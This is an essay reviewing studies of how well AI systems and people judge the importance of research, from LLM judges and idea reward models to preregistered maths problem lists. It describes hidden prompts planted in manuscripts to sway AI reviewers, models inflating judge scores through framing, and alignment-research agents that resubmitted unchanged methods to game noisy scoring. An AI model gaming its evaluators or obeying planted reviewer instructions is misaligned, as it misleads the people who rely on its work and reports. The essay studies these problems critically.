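Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, again relied on opinion, but collected it more carefully. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them, with four people scoring each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

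At first, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Sometimes they disagreed about whether a technique would work, and sometimes one of them had misread the proposal. After discussion, the researchers' high-confidence judgements agreed with those of people outside the discussion 68 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the labels on these pairs 77 per cent of the time.

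The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60 per cent of the pairs. Most other models scored close to 50 per cent. Because there were so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. The gap between Fable 5 and people is therefore probably real, but the ranking of the models is not very reliable.

The 77 per cent figure measures how often experts agree in cases selected for agreement, not how often they are right about which safety research matters. On the unselected proposals, with no discussion, the experts did about as badly as the models did on the selected ones. Baig and colleagues did not carry out any of the 135 proposals, so when Fable 5 disagrees with the experts about a pair, nobody knows which would have been the better project.

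Some of the models' errors came from judging how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. The researchers, who wrote or selected the questions, told both human raters and models not to focus on this, but the models often did. Fable 5 agreed with the labels on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its total was 60 per cent, so it must have agreed on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

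Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some of the models. This is not encouraging, because the models' explanations often showed them checking which techniques a particular researcher liked, as someone seeking a grant from that researcher might.

Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance here, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

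One reader of *TASTE* objected in a comment that neither the people nor the models had "enough resources" for "a considered opinion". Before the discussion, the researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and the models could not search the web. This seems a fair criticism if the test is meant to measure the best that experts can do. The objection is a weaker defence of peer review, since busy reviewers and funders often make quick judgements too.

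### Conflicting results

LLM judges' performance seems to vary widely between these studies. Schopf and Färber's models did no better than random guessing. Sternlicht and colleagues showed Opus 4.6 one idea at a time and asked whether it was novel. The model reached a macro-F1 of 80.5 on human ideas and 88.9 when AI-written ideas made up the lower group. With two groups of equal size, guessing would give about 50. Wang and colleagues used Schopf and Färber's scale with a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, and compared its scores with the average ratings of three doctoral students. The correlation was 0.68 for novelty relative to a supplied set of papers and 0.50 for novelty relative to the wider literature.

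Newer models probably explain part of this. But Wang and colleagues' comparison covers only 20 ideas, so the true value behind the 0.50 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Sternlicht and colleagues asked judges to separate the top of a conference from the bottom, or from a model's first attempt, whereas every proposal in *TASTE* came from the same model with the same elaborate prompting. Both people and models seem to do better at telling very good work from very bad than at choosing among respectable candidates, which is what most decisions about credit involve. The NeurIPS committees agreed on most rejections but only about half of acceptances.

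Studies also disagree about whether AI ideas are more novel than human ones. Si and colleagues' reviewers said they were, while the professor who checked Sternlicht and colleagues' labels found none of the 30 AI-written ideas novel. Si and colleagues compared a large, filtered set of AI ideas with ideas that researchers mostly made up on the spot, whereas the professor compared single attempts by a modest model with some of the best papers at ICLR, spending about ten minutes on each pair. Neither result supports a general claim about AI and human originality, and both studies used models well behind those of December 2026.

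## What happens when a system is optimised to impress a judge of importance?

Tests of LLM judges such as *TASTE* mostly used ideas that nobody had written or selected to please the judge. But an AI system that does research may write a thousand ideas and keep the one the judge scores highest, or its developers may train it to score well. The top-scoring ideas are then partly the ones the judge overrated most.

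### The best of a thousand ideas

Suppose each idea has a true value V and a judge scores it S = V + ε, where the error ε is independent of V. Both V and ε are normally distributed with mean 0, and their variances are 1 and 4 respectively. This judge would pick the better of two random ideas about 65 per cent of the time.

The scores have variance 1 + 4 = 5. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the winning idea scores about 3.24 × √5, or 7.2. Only part of a high score comes from value, and that part is the share of the variance that value contributes:

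$$\text{expected value given } S \;=\; \frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)}\,S \;=\; \frac{S}{5}.$$

The winner is therefore worth about 1.45, and the other 5.8 points of its score are error. A perfect judge would have picked an idea worth 3.24. Selection still helped, because a random idea is worth 0 on average and the winner has only about a 5 per cent chance of being worth less than 0.

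| Ideas written | Winner's score | Winner's value | Winner's value with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.69 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.12 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.45 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.9 | 2.17 | 4.86 |

Writing more ideas keeps raising the winner's value, but four fifths of its score is error however many are written. Better judging is a more efficient way to raise the winner's value. Averaging four judges with independent errors cuts the error variance to 1, and the best of 1,000 ideas then has a value of 2.29, higher than the best of a million with one judge. If the four judges all make the same mistakes, averaging them doesn't help.

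So far the errors have been due to luck, but a system can also raise them directly, for example by using a confident tone or mentioning a famous problem. If this adds 5 points to every idea's score, the ranking stays the same and the winner is still worth 1.45. But funders and conferences often use a pass mark. With a pass mark of 7, about one idea in 1,100 passed before the increase, and those that passed were worth 1.52 on average. With the extra 5 points, nearly one in five passes, and their average worth falls to 0.64.

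The ranking also gets worse if some ideas are framed much better than others. Suppose framing adds another independent error with variance 16. The top-scoring idea out of 1,000 now scores 14.9, about twice as much as before, but is worth only 0.71, about half as much as before.

Framing can also take effort away from the research. If an hour of experiments raises an idea's value by 0.1 and an hour of rewriting raises its score by 0.5, a system trained on the score will learn to rewrite. More training can therefore make the ideas worse. By contrast, more selection never lowers the winner's expected value when the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed.

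### More convincing answers

This effect is hard to measure for judgements of importance because nobody knows the true values. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured it on school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. A small Qwen model answered the problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on its verdicts. After two rounds, it accepted 94 per cent of its answers, up from 72 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate didn't become inflated and accuracy rose slightly.

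Accuracy was so low because Zhou had stopped the model from reasoning before it answered. If a share *a* of answers is correct, the judge's acceptance rate can exceed the true rate by at most 1 − *a*. When the model could reason, 84 per cent of its answers were correct before training, and the gap after training was only about 9 percentage points. This limit is of little use for judgements of importance, because if one theorem in a hundred matters, a judge can wrongly rate the other 99 as important.

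Other judges also accepted many of the same wrong answers. Zhou tested a panel that accepted an answer only if models from three families all accepted it. The panel accepted 44 per cent of the wrong answers before training and 65 per cent afterwards, although the training had not used the panel. When Zhou trained a model against the panel, the figure rose from 41 to 73 per cent. The judges' errors were not independent, so adding judges helped much less than it does in the calculation with four judges.

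Selection without any training had a similar effect on computer programs. When the judge chose among 16 attempts at each task, its approval of the chosen program rose from about 47 to 88 per cent, but the share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27 to 29 per cent.

Zhou found that a judge told to recompute the answers to mathematics problems still accepted 72 per cent of wrong ones, but making it write down its own answer before using the one it was given cut this to 1 per cent. The judge could solve the problems all along, but seeing a plausible answer had swayed it. This remedy requires a question with a definite answer that the judge can find, and "How important is this theorem?" has no such answer. Zhou suggests that a judge of open-ended work could commit to its marking criteria in advance, but has not tested this.

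### Reward models for research ideas

A reward model scores another model's outputs, and developers use the scores to select outputs or train that model. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built one from citations. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with many more citations than the other, and trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. The best model was right 83 per cent of the time, and did equally well on papers published after its training data ended.

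They then used a smaller version of the judge to train a model that proposes follow-up ideas to existing papers. The model wrote several ideas for each paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three other language models voted on the results and preferred the larger trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5 per cent of the time.

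This is weak evidence that the ideas were more important, because the voters were also language models and, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, nobody tested the ideas by experiment. When an ordinary language model without citation training supplied the reward, the ideas still won 73 per cent of the time. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training against any LLM judge, perhaps because the voters tend to pick the same kinds of ideas as the judge. Tong and colleagues also define potential impact as expected citations, so proposing the much-cited "fractional derivative" would count as excellent taste.

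*IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges work more widely, using a benchmark of 3,056 comparisons based on conference reviews, citations and experts' opinions. The best of 23 existing methods picked the idea from the better-reviewed paper 62.8 per cent of the time. Tong and colleagues' judge did best on citations, but got only 60.6 per cent right here, and was close to guessing on reviews. On 50 pairs that set a human idea against an AI-written one, it agreed with the experts only 20 per cent of the time. A developer who used it to train an idea generator might therefore reward the features that experts dislike in AI-written ideas.

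Xin and colleagues trained their own reward model, also called IdeaReward, on 19,670 pairs from several kinds of evidence. The better version scored 67.8 per cent on reviews, 72.4 per cent on citations and 98 per cent on pairs of human and AI-written ideas. Some of the training pairs also compared human ideas with AI-written ones, so the last figure may partly reflect the model's ability to recognise AI writing. The researchers report, however, that simple shortcuts do not explain its overall performance. The benchmark also excludes close comparisons. For instance, the more cited paper in a pair must have at least twice the citation rate of the other.

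They also tried IdeaReward on a small selection task. For each of 60 topics, it chose the best of seven AI-written ideas, and two experts compared its choice with those of other judges. Excluding ties, the experts preferred its choice to GPT-5.5's in 63 per cent of comparisons, which could be chance. Its lead over a general-purpose reward model was large and statistically significant. These results are encouraging, but choosing one idea out of seven optimises only weakly against the judge. Training a generator against it for thousands of steps would be a much harder test.

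Another of their experiments suggests that such a generator might get high marks for novelty from AI evaluators by copying published work. They took 50 ideas from papers already published in 2025, removed the identifying details, and asked four AI evaluators how novel the ideas were. Each evaluator called between 42 and 100 per cent of them novel. The one that called them all novel had retrieved the original paper in 80 per cent of cases. IdeaReward was not among the four, but it reads only the idea, so it can't check whether someone has already published it.

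### Papers written for AI reviewers

Authors can also try to influence an AI reviewer. In 2025, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* documented more than a dozen manuscripts on arXiv that contained hidden instructions to language models. Most asked for a positive review, and some told the model to praise the paper's impact, rigour and novelty. Such a paper can still be entirely correct, because the instruction is meant to change the reviewer's opinion of it.

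Journals and conferences can search for hidden text, but ordinary presentation is harder to police. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place, using methods such as exaggerating the gains, choosing flattering comparisons and polishing the presentation. A panel of three OpenAI models, with a pass mark based on real conference decisions, accepted up to 82 per cent of these papers. The reviewing models often raised integrity concerns and still gave passing scores. When the researchers told them to look for fabrication, they did barely better than chance.

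These papers were false, so better checks of data and code could have caught them. But the same presentation could make a correct, trivial result look important, and those checks would find nothing fabricated. The reviewing models are old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. On the other hand, the system that wrote the papers had no information about its reviewers and got no feedback from them, so a real author could be better at impressing them.

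An author who has access to the reviewing model can test many versions of a paper on it. In the model above, suppose that the judge's error depends on the wording and is independent for each of 20 versions of one abstract. The highest-scoring version will score about 3.7 points above the paper's true value on average, although every version describes the same research. The author keeps this advantage if the conference uses the same reviewing model, because it will tend to repeat its errors.

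*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 230 publications and institutional records on the subject. It concludes that tests on a fixed set of papers can overestimate how reliable AI reviewers will be once authors can query them and adapt. It also cautions that a higher score for the same research doesn't prove manipulation, since the new version may be clearer. This makes a rule against writing for AI reviewers hard to enforce, because rewriting an abstract until a model understands it is good practice, but authors can also do it to get a higher score.

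### A case where selection worked

Using a language model to select claims can find better ones. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, report a preregistered study, with criteria written down before each stage. They used NAS-Bench-201, a public table of how well every neural network in a small family performs. Language models proposed claims about these networks, for example that one change helps more when another part of the network has a certain setting. Of the 1,740 possible claims of this kind, the table shows that 198 are true.

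When Claude Sonnet wrote ten claims directly, 79 per cent were true. In the better procedure, it drafted 30, and a separate call was instructed to keep ten that it judged true but predicted other models would rate as doubtful. Of these, 83 per cent were true. Yang and Shi mainly measured how far the number of true claims exceeded the number predicted by a panel of other models. This excess rose by 1.77 claims per set of ten. Keeping the ten claims that seemed most likely to be true instead did not raise the excess, so the gain didn't come just from writing a larger pool.

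The share of true claims rises only slightly, and the larger gain on the main measure depends on a few repeated claims. Only 93 of the 240 claims that Sonnet kept were distinct, and removing ten of those 93 eliminates the gain over two of the three comparison groups. Yang and Shi tested the full procedure with only one model and one table. In addition, "surprising" here means surprising to other language models, which may not be what experts would find new or significant.

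In the same study, Yang and Shi had a model revise the procedure for writing claims so that an LLM judge would give them higher marks for novelty and quality. The marks rose, but the share of true claims fell from 79 to 43 per cent for Sonnet, from 87 to 28 per cent for Claude Opus and from 69 to 26 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The revised instructions banned two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious", and these were the kinds most often true. The revised procedure did similar damage on a second table. It came from a single optimisation run, so other runs might do less harm.

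An optimiser had also produced the successful procedure, but that optimiser's score depended on whether the claims were true. This score was still faulty, because Yang and Shi had asked the panel only for the probability that an effect was higher under some condition, and treated the remainder as the probability that it was lower. The remainder included the chance of no real effect, so none of the true "lower" claims counted as surprising, although they made up more than half of all true claims.

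Because of this fault, Claude models seemed to produce more surprising truths when they could run small experiments before proposing claims. For Opus on NAS-Bench-201, nearly all of the apparent gain came from proposing more "higher" claims. The false finding passed three preregistered stages before an outside audit led Yang and Shi to correct the measure.

### AI systems that do safety research

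AI developers already use AI agents for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems found in small open models, including deception and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, proposing and testing training methods and sharing their results.

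Chen and colleagues designed the scoring to be hard to game. It combined three to five benchmarks in a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. Agents never saw the test questions, and a method failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the original model on another benchmark that the agents had not known about.

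The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers had proposed something. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores, which Chen and colleagues point out biases it upwards. Some agents tried to exploit the noise. Chen and colleagues caught rule-breaking in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of these attempts became a reported method.

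In two extra runs, agents could try a method only if an LLM judge rated it as novel enough. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 on one problem and from 42 to 66 on the other, well above those of the human ideas. Raising the scores had no consistent benefit. In a separate audit of the models' behaviour, one novel method did much better than the ordinary winner and the other did worse.

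People had chosen the ten problems and the benchmarks, so the agents never had to decide what was important. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risk is greater in work without such benchmarks. The researchers are concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a more capable one. They think such work could go badly even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

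They mainly argue that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. In an invented example, a model's papers contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80. Training removes 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20. That leaves 28 errors, of which reviewers would catch only 8, or 29 per cent instead of 80. The research has improved, but a clean review is much weaker evidence that any remaining problem is minor. The outcome is worse if training also teaches the model new errors that reviewers can't see, as in Zhou's experiment.

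Bowkis and colleagues add that AI-written papers are likely to share mistakes. If ten papers conclude that a system is safe but rely on the same wrong assumption, they provide little more evidence than one. In most sciences, later work would eventually expose the error, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system first.

One reply is Joe Carlsmith's argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that developers should first automate work that experiments or formal methods can evaluate, then use large amounts of that work to help automate conceptual research. He thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary biology or computer science, which people evaluate fairly well, while the part resembling philosophy or futurism is harder to evaluate.

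This seems a sensible order, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the first step is practical. But the two kinds of work are hard to separate. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even a routine experiment involves many judgements about which behaviour to look for and how to interpret it. An agent could do very well on a deception benchmark that misses the kind of deception that matters.

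Another reply is that the judge can be updated while the system learns to please it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments, with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, playing the part of a human expert. Training on a weaker judge's scores gave Haiku only 39 per cent of the improvement it got from training directly on the expert's scores, and then the expert's opinion of its plans began to fall. When the researchers regularly retrained the weaker judge on the expert's written comments about Haiku's latest plans, Haiku achieved the full improvement with a tenth as many expert assessments as direct training used.

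This is good evidence that a small amount of expert time can keep a cheap judge useful. It doesn't address Bowkis and colleagues' main concern, because the experiment uses the expert's score as the ground truth. A judge trained to copy the expert will also copy any blind spots the expert has. Even direct training on the expert's scores eventually made the outputs repetitive, and Ye and Benton had to stop the training by hand.

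Researchers are also trying to improve conceptual judgement. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a dataset for comparing models' ratings of critiques of arguments with those of human experts, and discusses whether the experts' ratings can also be used for training. Bowkis and colleagues consider training on easier tasks in the hope that the skill carries over to harder ones, but someone would still have to judge the harder work to find out whether it had. They also consider breaking a hard question into parts that people can judge. Some parts would still need difficult judgements, and current methods don't handle errors shared between the parts.

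They suggest testing these approaches on research projects that finished after a model's training data ended, since the researchers know the results but the model wasn't trained on them. They also propose using questions that only specialists can judge. The specialists' answers would show whether a method helps non-specialists judge better or only makes them more confident.

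## Does choosing the problems in advance prevent gaming?

A research system can't tailor its write-up to sway the judges if they rated the problem's importance before it started work. Mathematicians can rate an open problem this way while nobody knows how to solve it. If the organisers also set the wording in advance, count every attempt and disclose the budget, a developer can no longer answer an easier version of the question or leave out failed attempts.

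Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has built two lists of this kind with the help of professional mathematicians. *FrontierMath*, which introduced the first list, calls it "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness of a set of math problems".

### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

The second list, FrontierMath Erdős, came out on 1 September 2026. Thomas Bloom went through the 652 problems still open on his website and picked the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, explain that a solution in either direction had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it, and had to interest many people in the field.

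This gave 68 conjectures. Where Erdős's wording allowed several questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest. This choice matters because literal readings accounted for 50 of Aletheia's 63 correct answers. Each conjecture has a fixed statement in Lean. The *Formal Conjectures* collection supplied 50 of these statements, and an AI pipeline translated the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. A model must prove either the statement or its negation.

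Each model could try each conjecture once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It could use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, but had no internet access or human help. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none.

Astra's score could easily have been higher. OpenAI had not yet published its prices, so the organisers charged it at an older model's rates, which turned out to be about half the real ones. Astra had disproved a third conjecture for what was really $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom left it out because it broke the $300 limit. They also made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the total to five:

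| Conjecture | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Primes that divide sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
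| 571 | How many edges a graph can have without containing a given graph | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Together, these attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 had between two and five attempts each, 172 attempts in total, and Astra solved none of them.

So one model on one list could have scored two, three or five. A company announcing its own model would have been tempted to say five. The official score is two because the organisers set the rule beforehand and kept to it.

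Astra's two successes against none are weak evidence that it is the better model, since two equally good models would produce a split that uneven about half the time. The repeated attempts are more convincing, because Astra solved conjectures 74 and 126 again in all eight later attempts, each time for less than $300, while each of the other four models had failed at both.

The results also seem to deserve the credit they got. Erdős dated conjecture 1 to 1931, when he was 18, and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". Take n positive whole numbers such that no two different selections from them have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number, N, must always be at least some fixed multiple of $2^n$. The best earlier construction got N down to about 0.22 × $2^n$.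 Astra proved that for any positive ε, however small, there are sets with

$$N \le \varepsilon\, 2^n,$$

so no fixed multiple works. Nobody had to reinterpret the question to make this an answer.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems (25 per cent) had been solved by 29 October, counting solutions from any source. OpenAI's October release, which came from a newer internal model, solved many of them at once. The September test had a solution rate of 3 per cent, but the 25 per cent figure is not based on a fixed budget or number of attempts.

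OpenAI disclosed more than usual this time. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, but that figure covers only successes. If each failure among the 4,000 or so attempted problems took as long, the computing time for each of the 372 families of results was closer to 32 hours. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts OpenAI used.

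### Which of Tao's complaints remain?

Tao had complained that reports of AI solving open problems leave out failures, costs, human help and overlap with earlier work. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody was comparing different models on the same problems. Their protocol addresses all these gaps except overlap with earlier work.

They try to limit that by using only open problems, which have no complete solution to copy. But an old paper may already contain most of the work needed to solve an open problem. Something similar seems to have happened on another of Epoch AI's tests, whose problems have known answers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The person who wrote the problem didn't know about the preprint.

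Contamination will also get worse with time. Future models may learn the 17 published solutions in training, so a model that scores 17 next year might not have solved any of them itself. Epoch AI plans to drop any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare models on the rest. At the end of October this wasn't yet necessary, because no tested model had a published training cutoff later than June.

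The protocol also misses important work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. The written proof is 18 pages, but the Lean version is 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't contain. A model with a $300 budget could find such a proof and still score zero. It would also score zero for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, such as the Collatz conjecture, although mathematicians would often treat that as resolving the question.

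Success under these rules is therefore good evidence that a system has done something worthwhile, while failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. That asymmetry is appropriate when the aim is to prevent undeserved credit.

### Four tiers of notability

Epoch AI's other list, FrontierMath: Open Problems, began as a pilot with 14 problems and had 50 by its launch in July 2026. Working mathematicians propose problems and rate how much a solution would matter. An editorial board of Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik then reviews them. The definitions below come from Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, and the examples come from the pilot.

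| Tier | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Someone posed it at least 10 years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It connects to broader questions but is not a priority for any large research programme. | A construction that gives a lower bound for certain Ramsey numbers |
| Solid result | Strong researchers in the area would be pleased if this were their typical standard of work, but few people outside the subfield would engage with it. | A family of surfaces, in characteristic 3, with arbitrarily many singular points |
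| Major advance | The median person in a broad area such as number theory would take note, and would probably learn at least the outline of the solution. | A polynomial whose roots have the symmetries of the Mathieu group M23 |
| Breakthrough | The median mathematician would want to know about it, even outside their own area. It could be one of the year's best results in all of mathematics. | An algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number 1 (whether passing the string through itself once can untie it) |

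These definitions are better than "important" or "very important" because they describe how particular people would react, and someone could ask those people. When the board hesitated between two tiers, it chose the lower one. Epoch AI thought it would be "disappointing to downgrade a problem's notability after it was solved".

Epoch AI has removed problems from its FrontierMath list after AI solved them. The first problem on the list that AI solved was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Brian had rated it moderately interesting and expected a solution to be publishable in a specialist journal. After AI solved it, he planned to write up the solution for publication. But Epoch AI's change log (2026) shows that it removed the problem on 31 July because, in hindsight, it judged the problem not notable enough.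 In March it had dropped another problem with an AI-generated solution, on the grounds that no solution would be publishable in its own right.

In Brian's case, the ten-year rule explains Epoch AI's change of mind better than the habit of calling a problem minor once a machine has solved it, because a conjecture from 2019 fails that rule whoever solves it. The advance rating was still useful, since without it nobody would know that the rating had changed.

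AI has also contributed to at least one solution higher up the scale. In August, Epoch AI recorded that Huang and colleagues had solved the M23 problem, which it rates as a major advance. It credited the solution to humans, because one member of the team had said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. The next day it provisionally credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668 by 668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A researcher at Anthropic had attributed that solution to three people and Claude. In September, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was instrumental but people directed it. Even when experts agree beforehand on how much a solution would matter, someone still has to judge afterward who deserves the credit.

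A custom program, called a verifier, must be able to check any solution to a problem on this list. In July, Epoch AI withdrew the unknotting problem and one about surfaces with many singularities because it no longer trusted their verifiers to recognise correct solutions. It later withdrew a problem that asked for a counterexample because the smallest one might be too large for the verifier. Epoch AI also guesses that between 10 and 40 per cent of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect system would fail on them.

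Requiring a verifier also excludes most important mathematics. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Romik notes that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis could in principle qualify, but a proof could not. The proof that Alpöge found with Claude in November would therefore not have qualified. Finding counterexamples is not AI's main strength either, since Leech and colleagues counted only 78 among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release.

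Failures are also less visible than on the Erdős list. Epoch AI runs each model four times on each problem, but in June it stopped showing failed attempts on its website. Companies can also buy the verifiers and test their models privately, though OpenAI was the only company that had done so at the July launch. A buyer must tell Epoch AI about any success, but the published condition doesn't mention failures. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says the list provides "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions, which is true of the number of problems but not the number of attempts.

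### Unrated problems and unpublished lemmas

OEIS Open fixes its problems in advance but does not rate them. Adamczewski built it from 492 conjectures in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which Tsoukalas and colleagues had automatically translated into Lean. Lean checks every solution, so the scores are as reliable as those for the Erdős list. But Adamczewski and Bloom describe the conjectures' mathematical significance as uncertain. A system might solve 200 of them without proving anything a mathematician would want to use. Fixing the list stops people from hiding failures, but ratings are still needed to show whether the solutions are valuable.

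First Proof, a project run by a group of mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have already solved. These are lemmas and similar questions that came up in their research, with short proofs that they had never published or posted online. Every problem is therefore solvable, and at least one mathematician needed the answer.

The first round had ten problems, and developers ran their own systems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after expert feedback, OpenAI thought at least five were probably correct but one it had been confident about was wrong. OpenAI's researchers had also prompted the model at times, so it is hard to tell how much the model did alone.

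In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty expert referees assessed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each and identities hidden on both sides. The referees considered novelty, exposition and the accuracy of citations as well as correctness, and could ask for minor or major revisions as a journal would. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's submission received a passing grade, though no single system necessarily solved all seven.

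Refereeing comes closer than a Lean check to what journals try to judge. A referee can object that the method in a correct proof is presented as new but is already known, or that nobody could learn anything from the proof. But the referees' opinions are subjective, and reviewing ten problems took roughly a hundred reports. The organisers would need as many again for the next set of systems. The contributors also had to choose problems with short proofs that they had already found. A solution adds little to mathematics when somebody already has one, so First Proof is a better test of a system's ability than of the importance of its results.

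### Ways around a fixed list

The choice of problems depends partly on taste. Bloom calls his selection "a very personal and subjective judgement". Seven of his 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets, a subject he and Erdős both particularly liked. These are sets of whole numbers in which every pair has a different sum. One new idea might settle all seven and raise a score by about ten percentage points. Three more entries are the possible answers, 5, 6 and 7, to a single question about colouring the plane, so one proof could resolve all three. Litt says the other list includes problems he does "not care for", though he defers to the specialists.

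Bloom had an easier task than the safety researchers in *TASTE*, who at first agreed little more than half the time about which proposals were better. He was picking the top tenth of a very uneven collection, and could see which problems mathematicians had worked on for decades, so the researchers' disagreement need not make his list worthless. He has also made at least one good prediction. *A Discovery by Accident?*, by vzocca, recounts that on 16 April 2026 Bloom put the unit distance problem on a list of his top ten Erdős problems, partly to show that they weren't all trivial. OpenAI didn't announce its disproof until 20 May, so nobody can say he promoted the problem to make the AI that solved it look good.

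Several mathematicians could each choose a list, and the problems that appear on most of the lists would depend less on one person's taste. A ranking by AI is a poorer substitute, because LLM judges have not been shown to be reliable enough. For example, Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems, but AI systems produced that ranking.

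**A famous problem can have an easy proof.** The Erdős–Sós conjecture (number 548), which dates from 1962, states that a graph with n nodes and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree (a connected network without loops) with k nodes. One collection of Erdős's problems called it "one of the most tantalizing problems in extremal graph theory". Adamczewski and Bloom describe Astra's proof as surprisingly short and elegant.

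The proof counts the same thing in two ways. Suppose the graph has m edges. Write out its nodes in every possible order, and for each order count the nodes that are joined to the first one. The total is 2m(n − 1)!, because each edge counts once from each end, and the other n − 1 nodes can follow in any order. An argument by induction shows that if some tree with k nodes is missing from the graph, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Therefore

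$$2m\,(n-1)! \le (k-2)\,n!, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \le \frac{(k-2)\,n}{2},$$

which is what the conjecture requires.

Bloom had thought it very likely that solutions to the problems on his list would contain important new ideas, though he warned that some might be surprisingly simple. The counting argument may be valuable if it works elsewhere, but the advance rating covers only the answer, so someone who wants to know whether the method matters still has to study it.

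Epoch AI tried to deal with this by publishing its caveats in advance. It wrote in its pilot that a solution would be less impressive if an overlooked paper already contained most of it, or if a company had used a month of supercomputer time on a search. These caveats are reasonable, and they are much more credible because Epoch AI wrote them before it knew which system's result they would count against.

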